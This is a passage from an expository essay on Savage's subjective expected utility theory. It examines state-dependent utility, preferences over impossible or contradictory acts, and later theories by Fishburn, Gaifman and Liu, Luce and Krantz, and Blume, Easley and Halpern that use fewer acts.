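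Ramsey's method has the same problem. An agent who is indifferent between getting the better prize if Ramsey's special proposition is true and getting it if the proposition is false need not think the two equally likely. The agent would also be indifferent if it thought the proposition had a one-third chance of being true and valued every prize twice as highly when the proposition was true. Ramsey's requirement of ethical neutrality makes this description less natural, but Baccelli argues that the requirement amounts to assuming that the problem has been solved.

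The argument is sound, but its force depends on the restriction to choices. Most people would not accept that restriction in daily life. For example, Mr. Smith's wife can find out what he thinks of her chances by asking him.

### Asking about stipulated probabilities

One remedy is to collect more information about the agent's preferences. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler draw on how an agent would revise its preferences after receiving new information about the likelihood of the states. In the version Baccelli discusses, the agent compares lotteries with stipulated probabilities over combinations such as "the operation has succeeded and I have $50".

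To see how this helps, compare two husbands. One thinks his wife has an even chance and would value money half as much if she died. The other gives her a two-thirds chance and would value money equally either way. Both are indifferent between winning $50 if she lives and winning $100 if she dies. We now ask each of them to suppose that her chance of survival is exactly one half, and to choose between these lotteries:

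- **Lottery A:** an even chance of "she lives and I have $50" or "she dies and I have nothing";
- **Lottery B:** an even chance of "she lives and I have nothing" or "she dies and I have $100".

The first husband is still indifferent, since the money adds 25 to the value of either lottery. The second prefers Lottery B, where the money adds 50 instead of 25. Their answers reveal how each man's utility depends on the state. We can then find his probabilities by dividing this dependence out of the products that his ordinary bets reveal.

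None of these lotteries is contradictory, because each prize comes with the state in which he receives it. So the method can work even if no consequence is possible in more than one state. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) uses hypothetical probabilities in a similar way for decisions that involve a risk of death.

A drawback of the method is that the husbands' answers are not choices. Nobody can offer Mr. Smith a lottery that makes his wife's chance of survival one half, so he has to say what he would prefer if he had different beliefs. We also have to assume that he accepts the stipulated probability and that he values money given each result just as he does in real bets. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, found that a method based on a single stipulated probability does not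 guarantee a unique answer, because the choice of that probability is arbitrary. Karni and Schmeidler's method, in which the agent compares lotteries with different stipulated probabilities, does guarantee a unique answer.

Even this method cannot recover the beliefs of a husband who would care about nothing if his wife died. It can show that he wouldn't care, so we would not infer that he thinks her death impossible, but it cannot show how likely he thinks it is. Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must go beyond choices.

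### Letting the agent influence events

Another remedy still relies only on choices but lets the agent affect which event occurs. Drèze gives the example of an archer who bets on whether he will hit a target. If he wins money by missing, he can miss on purpose. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Drèze models it in *Espérance morale avec risque moral* by having the agent choose an unobserved strategy along with each act.

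Moral hazard usually makes beliefs harder to infer, but it can also rule out the alternative descriptions. Suppose the election expert could campaign for the government without any loss to herself, and that this would raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7. She will campaign only when she has more to gain from a government victory. To redescribe her original beliefs as 0.8 and 0.2, we multiplied the first probability by 1.6 and the second by 0.4, and adjusted the utilities to compensate. The adjusted utilities must stay the same when she campaigns, so we have to multiply 0.7 and 0.3 by the same two factors. This gives 1.12 and 0.12, which add up to 1.24 and so can't be her probabilities. Only the factors 1 and 1 give probabilities that add up to 1 in both cases.

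Baccelli proves a general version of this result. The agent needs at least as many independent ways of influencing the states as there are states, and it must lose nothing by using its influence, or always lose the same amount. Utility may depend on the state, but this dependence must be the same for every act, or the problem would return for each act separately.

Karni's own theory also relies on influence. In one example, a patient learns his cholesterol level, chooses a diet and exercise plan, and takes out insurance. Karni looks for an insurance contract whose payments exactly offset the direct effect of each state of health. With such a contract, the patient no longer cares which state of health occurs, so his test result does not affect how strongly he prefers one plan to another. This pattern is observable in the patient's choices, and Karni uses it to identify constant utility without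 assuming it.

These methods cannot help with Mr. Smith, who has no influence over the operation. They also abandon part of Savage's theory, in which the agent does not control the states. Drèze and Rustichini maintain that probabilities can be separated from state-dependent utilities only as far as the agent can influence the states. Baccelli disagrees. Suppose the expert cannot campaign, but she puts the government's chances anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7 and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility in that range. The two ends of the range rule out other descriptions of her beliefs and utilities, just as her campaigning did. But someone who judges bets this way violates Savage's postulates, so this approach cannot identify the beliefs of people who satisfy them.

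### Whether a convention is enough

One could reply that Savage needs only some unique probability, which a convention can supply. If all the descriptions predict the same choices, we may as well use the simplest. Some economists go further and use only the products of probability and utility, which are enough to predict much of what people do.

The expert's probabilities still depend on the convention after she learns from new evidence. Suppose a poll result is four times as likely if the government is going to win as if it is going to lose. If the expert starts from 0.5, her probability that the government wins rises to 0.8. If she starts from 0.8, it rises to about 0.94. Once we include the matching utilities, a given prize counts four times as much toward expected utility if the government wins as if it loses under either description, so both still predict the same bets.

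Karni points to an exception, in which an insurer wants a customer to take care to avoid an accident. The insurer may describe the customer's current preferences correctly but attribute the wrong beliefs and utilities to him. When new information arrives and the policy has to change, the insurer can misjudge the customer's new preferences and offer a policy that he accepts but that gives him too little reason to take care.

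The reply succeeds for most other predictions, but it does not help someone who, like Mr. Smith's wife, wants to know what an expert believes. Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, concludes that true probability makes sense only as a basic notion that people report in words. Savage wanted preferences to make such reports unnecessary.

Savage could instead reply that he *defines* probability by preferences among bets, so his probabilities cannot be wrong. But then a man who thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving can have a "probability" of two thirds that she will. For the theorem to reveal how confident the man is, we also have to know that the prizes would be worth the same to him whether or not she survives.

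The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggest that an inference to the best explanation supports taking the derived probabilities and utilities as the agent's real beliefs and desires. This is convincing for Savage's bet on the brown and white eggs, since few people would value a dollar differently depending on which egg was good. For Aumann's husband, the same inference supports a state-dependent utility, because we know that losing a wife can change how much someone values other things. In both cases we rely on prior knowledge of what people want, but Savage hoped to derive their desires, as well as their beliefs, from their preferences.

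## Whether a rational person can rank impossible acts

As the philosopher James Joyce (1999) explains in *Savage's Theory*, Savage wanted his postulates to be norms of rationality that justify maximising expected utility without assuming it. But P1 requires a preference or indifference between any two acts in the domain. If the domain contains every function from states to consequences, anyone who has no attitude to Gamble 4\* violates P1 and so counts as irrational. A defender of the full domain has to show either that a rational person can rank such acts or that the theory does not really require this.

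### Imagining impossible acts

One defence is that a person can rank an act she could never perform, as long as she can imagine it. Someone who can never fly or turn invisible can still say which she would prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a stroll. Savage's domain includes an act that gives her a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. She could not choose this act, but she can imagine it, perhaps by supposing that a neighbour will spray her with a hose if it doesn't rain. She would surely rank it below a comfortable stroll with the umbrella.

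Some critics object even to acts like this. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* criticizes Savage's theory for making the agent consider causal connections that the agent rules out as physically impossible, an objection it attributes to the mathematician Ethan Bolker. One reason to worry is that the agent can imagine such a connection in several ways, some of which change the beliefs that Savage wants to measure.

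Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of drought. We ask her to compare renting out her land (utility 40) with an impossible act that yields a bumper harvest (utility 100) in a drought and no harvest (utility 0) otherwise. If she imagines a seed that grows only in dry soil, the impossible act is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, so she prefers the rent. If she imagines farming in a desert region where half the years are dry, it is worth 50, so she prefers the act. Savage needs the first answer. He would have to tell her to imagine different causes but keep her beliefs about the states, which most people could probably manage in a simple case.

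No instruction of this kind helps with a contradictory act. Suppose the shopper tries to imagine having lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. If she pictures a hot day, she is no longer imagining the cold state. If she pictures drinking lemonade in the cold, she is imagining a different consequence.

A rational person could calculate an impossible act's value without picturing the act. If heat and cold are equally likely, hot-weather lemonade has a utility of 10 and cold-weather cocoa a utility of 8, then having whichever drink suits the weather has an expected utility of 9. The contradictory act that yields hot-weather lemonade in both states has an expected utility of 10, so she should prefer it. But this calculation starts from the probabilities and utilities that Savage wants to derive from her preferences.

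People sometimes want contradictory things. Amateur mathematicians kept trying to square the circle long after Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it impossible in 1882. A wish like this might support a rough comparison, but Savage's proof requires very fine ones. To measure the utility of a five-egg omelette, the cook had to treat a bet on 819 coin sequences differently from a bet on 820. It is hard to see what basis anyone could have for comparing two contradictory acts that precisely.

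### Preferences that no choice could express

Broome calls a preference *practical* if the person could face a choice between the two alternatives, and *nonpractical* if not. In *Weighing Goods* and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he uses the distinction to argue against a view of rationality that he traces to David Hume. Hume thought that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch a finger need not be irrational. An extreme Humean thinks no preferences are irrational. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational, but thinks some combinations are, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Many people who use decision theory hold the moderate view, since the usual postulates restrict combinations of preferences without specifying what anyone should want.

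In *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, Hadrien Mamou reconstructs Broome's argument, which uses the example of Maurice, whose preferences seem circular. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home.

Maurice replies that we have described his alternatives too coarsely. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. So there are really four alternatives, and he ranks them as follows:

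home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering.

This ranking is transitive. Some divisions of this kind also seem fair to allow. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses between two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one, and nobody would call this guest irrational.

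But the same method can reconcile any pattern of choices with transitivity. If Maurice is never indifferent, there are 2³ = 8 ways he could choose from the three pairs, and two of these are circular. Once we divide "home" in two, the three choices link the four alternatives in a chain, with one way of staying at home at each end. The choices can no longer form a circle, so all eight patterns are compatible with transitivity. With more options, we can divide every option according to what it is chosen over. Ten options then become 90 alternatives, each of which appears in only one of the 45 possible choices, so transitivity cannot rule out any pattern.

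The same thing happens to P2 in the Allais problem. Once "$0 after passing up a sure $2,400" is a separate consequence, we can find utilities to fit any combination of preferences between Gambles 1 and 2\* and between Gambles 3 and 4. Even someone who prefers Gamble 2\* and Gamble 3 can satisfy P2, as long as they would rather win nothing after passing up a sure prize than win nothing without having passed one up.

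#### What would give transitivity its force

Transitivity can still restrict Maurice's choices if rationality also restricts his nonpractical preferences, which are preferences between alternatives he could never choose between. Three of the six pairs among his four alternatives are nonpractical. For example, he can never choose between staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of going mountaineering. His ranking commits him to preferring the first. If rationality required him to be indifferent between them, his ranking and the three choices that led to it would be irrational.

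Broome suggests two principles that would have this effect. The first counts two alternatives as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows us to divide alternatives as finely as we like, but requires a person to be indifferent between them unless some difference makes a preference rational. If looking like a coward is no reason to mind staying at home, Maurice's choices are irrational under either principle.

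A Humean cannot accept either principle, because both rule out certain preferences regardless of what else the person prefers. Broome concludes that even a moderate Humean must accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences". The moderate view then lets people choose however they like, as the extreme view does.

The argument suggests a reason for Savage to want preferences that no choice could express, since without them his postulates may not constrain the choices people actually make. But it also suggests that having such preferences is not enough, because the theory must also specify which of them are rational, and Savage's postulates restrict only how they relate to one another.

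#### Dreier's test

James Dreier tries to rescue the moderate Humean by using the nonpractical preferences that Maurice already has, so that nobody has to tell Maurice what to care about. We can ask Maurice which he would pick if he could choose between turning down Rome to stay at home and going mountaineering. If he would stay at home, he cares about what he turns down, and his choices are rational. If he failed to notice that his preferences were circular, or noticed and did not care, his choices are irrational.

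The question describes a choice that could never occur, since anyone who stays at home when they could go mountaineering is staying at home instead of mountaineering. Dreier treats it as a thought experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites him as holding that the nonsensical acts in Savage's domain are not such an important problem.

Mamou objects that Dreier's test gives the wrong results. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to staying at home because she loves skiing, and she likes Rome even more. But she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She has no special feelings about turning down the mountains, and nothing suggests that she would rather stay at home than ski, even if the alternative to staying at home were Rome. She fails the test, although her choices seem reasonable. Alanis is like Mauricette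 except that she enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome even more than skiing, so she passes. Mamou doubts that this extra preference is what makes her choices rational.

Mauricette's case shows only that Dreier's question is about the wrong pair for her. If we divide "Rome" instead of "home", her ranking is

Rome instead of mountaineering > mountaineering > home > Rome instead of home,

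and we can ask whether she would rather go to Rome, with the mountains as the alternative, than stay at home. She would. Mamou anticipates a repair along these lines, but thinks that it asks too much. People would have to examine all the preferences of this sort that they might have before they could call their choices rational, and the test still would not explain why they have them. This is a fair complaint about a test that people must apply to themselves. It is less of a problem if we only want to know what their consistency consists in.

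#### Mamou's answer to Broome

Mamou thinks the moderate Humean can answer Broome without any such test. Decision theory assumes that the description of a problem is complete, and Maurice cannot claim this for both of his descriptions. His preferences are intransitive if the description with three alternatives is complete, but not if the one with four is. Moderate Humeanism, like decision theory, does not determine which description is correct. Mamou suggests Broome is making a kind of "category mistake".

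Mamou supports this with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. But when the experimenters describe the same programmes by how many people will die, most people prefer the second. Theorists who call this inconsistent assume that "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same consequence, and that people care about nothing else. Mamou would leave the question of whether those assumptions hold to a separate theory of how to represent decisions.

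This answer moves Broome's problem to the new theory. If Maurice can still choose whatever description suits him, he can still justify any choices. If the theory prevents this, it may have to include a rule that some differences are not worth caring about, which is what Broome wanted. Mamou grants that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed at that stage.

The dispute also concerns a weaker requirement than the one Savage needs. Each of Maurice's four alternatives could happen, even though some could never be options in the same choice. He can sensibly say that he would feel better about having turned down Rome than about having turned down the mountains. But Gamble 4\* could not happen, whatever the other options were. Someone might accept all of Maurice's nonpractical preferences and still have no idea how to rank Gamble 4\*.

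### Extending the preferences that people have

Another way to defend the full domain is to say that nobody has to rank all the acts in it. Many philosophers already deny that rationality requires completeness, which means having a preference between every two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask only that preferences be *coherently extendible*, meaning that one could fill in the missing preferences without violating any requirement of rationality.

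Someone might prefer tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa without having compared tea with cocoa. We can extend her preferences by adding that she prefers tea to cocoa. If she also preferred cocoa to water and water to tea, her preferences would form a circle however we filled the gaps, so they would be irrational even though they are incomplete.

Savage's defender can treat the impossible acts the same way. The shopper need not have any attitude to hot-weather lemonade on a cold day. There only has to be some ranking of all the functions that satisfies the postulates and includes her preferences among the acts that make sense.

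Joyce accepts this defence for completeness but not for constant acts. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, he makes the same objection to a theory of Fishburn's that replaces constant acts with *mitigators*, Joyce's term for acts that can make up for anything good or bad that might happen. Fishburn's theory implies that, for any two events, there is an act that the agent would prefer to perform given the first event than given the second. Joyce argues that no act would make anyone prefer an asteroid destroying all life on earth within five minutes to a thousand years of worldwide peace and happiness.

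Joyce objects that requirements like these cannot be "explained away" as conditions on how preferences could be extended. Filling a gap in someone's preferences adds a comparison between two prospects she already takes seriously, whereas adding constant acts or mitigators introduces prospects that a reasonable person might consider impossible, so she could have good reason never to extend her preferences to them. Joyce prefers a theorem of Bolker's that needs neither constant acts nor mitigators, and he thinks we can read its structural requirements as conditions on extension.

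#### A causally impossible act

We can test Joyce's objection on the act that yields fine weather if a coin lands heads and rain if it lands tails. Someone who is certain that coins do not affect the weather considers this act impossible, so the objection applies. But we can infer a good deal about how she should rank the act from her existing attitudes. If she likes fine weather and thinks the coin is fair, she should rank it halfway between fine weather for certain and rain for certain. To do so, she has to suppose that one of her beliefs about causes is false while keeping the rest.

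This is more than filling a gap by thinking harder, but the result still expresses her own beliefs and desires. Joyce's objection therefore seems too strict if it treats all acts the agent considers impossible alike. The objection is stronger against mitigators, since changing our beliefs about causes would not help us find an act that makes up for the end of the world.

#### A contradictory act

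Suppose that, of her four consistent acts, the shopper most prefers to have the drink that suits the weather, then always lemonade, then always cocoa, and least prefers the drink that does not suit the weather. The table shows two ways to extend this ranking to contradictory acts. The first gives hot weather a probability of 0.5, with utilities of 12 for lemonade and 6 for cocoa in hot weather, and 4 for lemonade and 8 for cocoa in cold weather. The second gives hot weather a probability of 0.75, with utilities of 8 for lemonade and 4 for cocoa in hot weather, and 8 for lemonade and 16 for cocoa in cold weather.

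| | First extension | Second extension |
|---|---|---|
| Lemonade if hot, cocoa if cold | 10 | 10 |
| Always lemonade | 8 | 8 |
| Always cocoa | 7 | 7 |
| Cocoa if hot, lemonade if cold | 5 | 5 |
| **Hot-weather lemonade in both states** | **12** | **8** |
| **Cold-weather cocoa in both states** | **8** | **16** |

The two extensions rank the four consistent acts the same way but disagree about which of the two contradictory, constant acts is better. Her preferences among the consistent acts therefore give us no reason to favour either extension. Supposing that causes worked differently would not help, because she could not face a choice between the two constant acts in any world.

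Extendibility is also a weak requirement in this example. As long as her preferences among the four consistent acts satisfy P1 and P2, we can extend them using any probability of hot weather strictly between 0 and 1, with a coin added to satisfy P6. The only reason her preferences *should* be extendible is that they should satisfy P1 and P2, and we can give that reason without mentioning contradictory acts. Because so many extensions exist, the theorem no longer gives her a single probability.

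Savage's defender could narrow the choice by adding other consequences, such as money, that could occur in either kind of weather. If a dollar is worth the same to the shopper whether it is hot or cold, her bets on the weather will reveal the probability she assigns to each. Her preferences between drinks and money will then fix the utilities of the four drinks, leaving only one extension. But then her preferences among possible acts already reveal everything Savage wanted to know, so her supposed preferences among contradictory acts add nothing.

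### Preferences as dispositions to choose

Economists often define preferences in terms of choice to avoid questions about what goes on in people's minds. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, gives the definition common in their textbooks: a person prefers A to B if she would choose A over B, given the choice. This is close to Savage's own account of preference, and it makes completeness easy to satisfy, because people who face a choice have to choose.

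A disposition can exist even if nothing ever triggers it. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and the cook might be disposed to choose the bowl over the reverse bet even if nobody ever offers that bet. The difficulty with causally impossible acts is that the offer itself might change the agent's beliefs. Suppose a stranger promises the cook a perfect six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and a ruined one if it is good. The cook may suspect that the stranger has already inspected the egg. If that suspicion lowers the cook's probability of rot from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the choice will reflect the new probability, not the old one. As with the farmer, we have to stipulate that the cook's beliefs about the egg stay the same.

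The definition fails for contradictory acts. It depends on what the shopper would choose if she could choose hot-weather lemonade in both states, but she could not have that choice under any circumstances. Many logicians count a statement of the form "if this were so, that would be so" as true whenever the "if" part is impossible. On that view, it is true both that she would choose the contradictory act over always having cocoa and that she would choose always having cocoa over the contradictory act. If we take this to mean that she is indifferent between them, she must also be indifferent between the contradictory act and always having lemonade. By transitivity, she is then indifferent between always having lemonade and always having cocoa. The same reasoning applies to any two acts, so she has no strict preferences, which violates P5.

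If we instead count all such statements as false, the shopper has no attitude to the contradictory act and violates P1. We could count some as true and others as false, but then some fact about her other than how she would choose would have to determine which are true.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains a person's choices. In his later paper *Reasoning with Preferences?*, Broome says that preference is at its core a sort of comparative desire, though he finds it hard to distinguish reasoning with such preferences from reasoning about which things are better. Both views can account for Maurice's nonpractical preferences, because he can make a comparative judgement about two possible situations, or desire one more than the other, without being able to choose between them. But they don't explain what the shopper would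 be judging or desiring when she ranks hot-weather lemonade on a cold day.

Also, nobody could take advantage of her if she ranked such acts badly. A standard argument for transitivity, which the Encyclopedia calls the *money pump*, concerns a person who is willing to trade A for B and B for C but strictly prefers A to C. A trader can swap her A for B and her B for C, then charge her a small sum to swap C for A. She ends up with what she had at the start, minus the money. But this works only if the trader can supply all three. If B is Gamble 4\*, the first swap cannot take place, and she keeps her money however intransitive her preferences are. Savage could learn how she ranks these acts only by asking her, and nothing she could do or lose would show that her answer was wrong.

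## Versions of Savage's theory with fewer acts

Several theorists have tried to prove theorems like Savage's with fewer of the acts that nobody could perform. Fishburn, in *Subjective Expected Utility* (1981), describes a dilemma they all face. Simple and plausible postulates seem to require a large, orderly domain, and the postulates have to be complicated if the domain is to resemble real decisions. Marcel Richter, for example, found exact conditions for one form of expected utility with finitely many states and consequences. But the conditions involve abstract polynomial rings, and Fishburn thought they had little intuitive appeal.

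### Two constant acts

Savage can derive probabilities from bets with a single pair of prizes, and he needs the other constant acts only to derive utilities. Fishburn showed in 1970 that two constant acts can be enough to derive both, if the agent also ranks lotteries with known chances. In his theory, each of finitely many states has its own set of possible consequences, and an act assigns to each state a lottery over the consequences possible there. Only two consequences, one better than the other, have to be possible in every state. The derived probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique except for their zero point and unit. But the theory assumes some probabilities from the start, which Savage wanted to avoid.

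Gaifman and Liu removed the lotteries. Their 2018 theory keeps P1 to P6 and Savage's unstated assumption that splicing two acts produces another act, but requires only two constant acts, one of which the agent prefers to the other. Any other consequence only has to be *feasible*, meaning that some act yields it on a non-null event.

To apply this to the omelette, suppose a neighbour can provide either dry toast or a cooked breakfast, whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. On the first cook's scale, let the toast have a utility of 0 and the cooked breakfast 100. Splicing the three available acts and these two constant acts in every way gives 5 × 5 = 25 acts, while Savage's domain would contain 8 × 8 = 64. None of the 25 yields a six-egg omelette when the sixth egg is rotten.

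Bets between the cooked breakfast and the toast show that the cook gives the egg a 90 per cent chance of being good. A six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash is possible only if the egg is good. To find the utility of this outcome, Savage would compare a bet with the constant act that yields it. Gaifman and Liu instead use the act that yields it if the egg is good and toast if the egg is rotten.

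Suppose the cook is indifferent between this act and a bet on the coin that has a probability of 0.855 of yielding the cooked breakfast and otherwise yields toast. The toast contributes nothing to either side, so

0.9 × u = 0.855 × 100, and u = 95.

A five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash is possible only if the egg is rotten. If the cook is indifferent between a bet with a probability of 0.075 and getting this omelette if the egg is rotten and toast otherwise, the omelette's utility is 7.5 / 0.1 = 75. Savage's method gave the same utilities.

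#### Consequences whose value varies

The 2018 theory gives each feasible consequence a single utility, but two constant acts do not guarantee that a single utility will fit a person's preferences. Suppose the woman going on the picnic can swim only if the picnic is near water, and a swim is worth 80 to her in sunshine and 20 under cloud. No single utility for "a swim" will represent her preferences, yet they can satisfy P1 to P6, because P3 and P4 now apply only to the two consequences that have constant acts.

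Fishburn's 1970 theory deals with this through a postulate that requires the agent to rank two lotteries the same way in any two non-null states where both are possible. Gaifman and Liu could add a similar postulate, or treat a swim in sunshine and a swim under cloud as different consequences. Fuller descriptions like these add contradictory acts to the domain in Savage's theory, but not in Gaifman and Liu's, because neither kind of swim needs a constant act there.

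Gaifman and Liu had already proposed another solution in 2015, which lets the utility of a consequence depend on the event in which it occurs. If an act yields x₁ on event E₁, x₂ on E₂ and so on, its value is

U(f) = P(E₁) · u(E₁, x₁) + P(E₂) · u(E₂, x₂) + …

For the woman on the picnic, u(water and sunshine, swim) is 80. If sunshine and cloud are equally likely when the picnic is near water, u(water, swim) is 50. Two acts that offer the same consequences with the same probabilities can therefore differ in value.

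Karni's objection still applies to this *context-dependent* utility, because the derived probabilities are unique only if we treat each of the two reference consequences as equally good in every state.

#### Fewer events

Gaifman and Liu also reduce the number of events, which reduces the number of acts. Savage's proof requires the collection of events to be a *σ-algebra*, which means that whenever the collection includes every event in an infinite sequence, it also includes the event that at least one of them obtains. Savage thought this requirement was odd in a theory of finitely additive probability but saw no way to avoid it.

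He needs it to divide an event into equal halves. He first divides the event into two nearly equal parts and a small remainder. He then divides the remainder in the same way, leaving a new remainder at most half as probable, and repeats this without end. The infinitely many pieces on each side combine to form the two halves.

Gaifman and Liu stop after finitely many steps. They divide the states into two parts and a remainder, divide each part again, and continue until they have as many parts as they want. They then shrink the remainders together until their total is negligible compared with any one part, and add what is left to one of the parts. This gives nearly equally probable events, which is enough for the rest of Savage's derivation of probability.

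The cook therefore only has to consider events that depend on finitely many tosses of the coin. There are infinitely many such events, but they can be listed in a sequence, unlike the events in Savage's proof. The probabilities are still unique, but Gaifman and Liu prove that P6 can hold even if no event has a probability of exactly one half, one third or any other fraction of the form 1/n. When no bet matches an act exactly, they find the act's utility from bets that come as close as one likes.

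The main limitation of Gaifman and Liu's theory is that it covers only acts with finitely many consequences. Savage pointed out that this might seem almost no restriction in practice, since one could, for example, round the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond and ignore the chance of living beyond a thousand years. He resisted the argument because it would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics, where they greatly simplify problems. Gaifman and Liu reply that Savage's theory is supposed to explain what personal probability is, and that acts with finitely many consequences are enough for that purpose. This seems right, since an agent who could compare only such acts would still have definite degrees of belief.

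### Acts conditional on an event

In a theory Fishburn published in 1973 and 1974, the agent ranks pairs of an act and an event. The pair (bowl, good) stands for whatever would happen if the cook broke the egg into the bowl and the egg was good. The acts include lotteries over other acts. The theory has no separate set of consequences, so it has no constant acts.

Fishburn assumes that the value of an act given "A or B" lies between its value given A and its value given B. With his other postulates, this implies that for any two incompatible events,

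u(f, A or B) = P(A | A or B) · u(f, A) + P(B | A or B) · u(f, B).

The left-hand side's position between the other two values gives the probability. To the first cook, the bowl is worth 100 if the egg is good, 0 if it is rotten, and 90 when the cook doesn't know which, so the probability of a good egg is 0.9.

To put these values on one scale, the cook has to compare acts given different events. The first cook is indifferent between using the bowl without knowing the egg's condition and a lottery, given that the egg is good, with a two-thirds chance of using the bowl and a one-third chance of throwing the egg away. Both are worth 90, since ⅔ × 100 + ⅓ × 70 = 90. The second cook, who thinks the egg is as likely to be rotten as good, is indifferent when the chance of using the bowl is only four ninths, since 4/9 × 120 + 5/9 × 66 = 90. The two cooks made the same choices among the three available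 acts, but Fishburn's theory can distinguish them without impossible acts.

However, like Karni and Schmeidler's hypothetical lotteries, these comparisons require the cook to report preferences that no decision could reveal, because nobody can choose whether the egg is good.

#### Mitigators

Fishburn also needs a substitute for constant acts. He assumes that, for any two incompatible events A and B, there is an act that the agent would rather perform given A than given B, and another for which the reverse is true. Some lottery over these two acts is then equally good given either event.

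The cook has such acts. Using the bowl is better given a good egg, and throwing the egg away is better given a rotten one, because then nothing is wasted. A lottery with a one in eleven chance of using the bowl and a ten in eleven chance of throwing the egg away is worth about 72.7 in both cases. Because its value is the same in both states, it can be used in place of a constant act even though its consequences differ. This lottery is a simple example of what Joyce calls a mitigator.

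But Fishburn's assumption applies to all pairs of incompatible events, so Joyce's asteroid example in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* counts against it. Nobody has an act that would be better given the asteroid than given a thousand years of peace.

The assumption can also fail in ordinary cases. Aumann's husband might prefer any act given that his wife survives to any act given that she dies, so no lottery over his acts could make up for her death. Fishburn conceded that the assumption sometimes fails in realistic situations, but thought that a theory without constant acts needs something like it. He also needed a technical assumption about sets of three events, without which the derived probabilities may not add up correctly.

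#### Luce and Krantz

In 1971, R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz published a different theory of conditional acts, in which an act is a function from the states in some non-null event to consequences. Different acts can be defined on different events. Fishburn illustrates this with someone travelling from New York to Boston by air or by bus. Taking a particular flight is a function defined only on the states that matter to air travel, and taking a particular bus only on those that matter to bus travel. The traveller can therefore actually choose between acts conditional on different events.

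Luce and Krantz assume that restricting an act to part of its event produces another act, and that combining two acts whose events do not overlap does too. They obtain unique probabilities, and utilities that are unique except for their zero point and unit, without needing a constant act that covers all the states. To assign utilities to consequences, they assume that each consequence has an act that yields it throughout some non-null event, and that acts that yield the same consequence throughout their events are equally good, whichever events they cover.

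Their replacement for the missing acts is another strong assumption, that for any act on one event there is an equally good act on every other non-null event. The cook's three acts satisfy Fishburn's assumption but not this one, since using the bowl is worth 0 if the egg is rotten and none of the acts is worth less than 70 if it is good. Joyce's asteroid is also a problem, because some act given the asteroid would have to be as good as the best act given a thousand years of peace.

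Some of the probabilities are also hard to interpret. If we combine a flight with a bus journey, the theory assigns a probability to the "air" event. Luce and Krantz suggest that this is the probability of some outside event, like a coin toss, that decides between the two journeys. It can't be the probability that the traveller will choose to fly, since someone who prefers flying would presumably fly for certain.

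This interpretation becomes strained when we combine restricted acts. Suppose the outside event has a probability of 0.6 and bad weather has a probability of 0.2. Now combine the flight, restricted to bad weather, with the bus, restricted to good weather. The theory gives the flight a weight of

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27.

The traveller would have to imagine a device that chooses the journey, with the assumed weather depending on its choice. Fishburn concluded that the theory had serious problems of interpretation. He still rated Savage's theory among the best available, despite its constant acts.

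### Acts as programs

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) starts with *tests*, which are statements such as "the egg is good", and primitive choices, such as using the bowl, instead of states and consequences. An act is a short program built from these, such as "if the egg is good, use the bowl; otherwise use the saucer". The agent needs preferences only over some chosen set of programs, which could be just the cook's three available acts, and may be unable to compare some of them.

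They then construct the states from the tests. With n tests there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, and the agent may rule some of these out. If the agent can compare all the programs in the set, the remaining combinations can serve as the states. Otherwise, each state may also have to specify a way to rank the programs the agent can't compare.

#### Cancellation

The main postulate, *cancellation*, concerns two equally long lists of programs, paired off in order. It applies when, for every combination of test results, both lists lead to each primitive choice the same number of times. If the agent likes the program from the first list at least as much as the one from the second in every pair but one, then in the remaining pair it must like the program from the second list at least as much as the one from the first.

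With lists of two programs, this gives P2. Longer lists give requirements that P2 does not. Suppose a cook prefers "bowl if good, saucer if rotten" to the reverse, and "saucer if good, throw away if rotten" to the reverse. The cook must then like "bowl if good, throw away if rotten" at least as much as its reverse. Blume and colleagues describe a ranking of nine acts that satisfies transitivity and a version of P2 but violates this requirement. In Savage's theory, the requirement follows from the other postulates with the help of the extra acts. On a small domain, it is not enough to restate P2 so that it applies only to the spliced acts that exist, as Chu and Halpern do.

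Blume and colleagues prove that an agent with complete preferences satisfies cancellation exactly when some set of states, set of consequences, probability and utility represents those preferences. In the proof, they first give each primitive choice a separate value in each state, then divide the consequences finely enough for a single utility function to represent these values. For example, using the bowl can have one consequence when the egg is good and another when it is rotten.

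#### The loss of uniqueness

The price is that neither the probability nor the utility is unique. In one example, there is a single test t and two primitive choices, a and b. The agent ranks the four possible programs as follows:

a > (a if t, otherwise b) > (b if t, otherwise a) > b.

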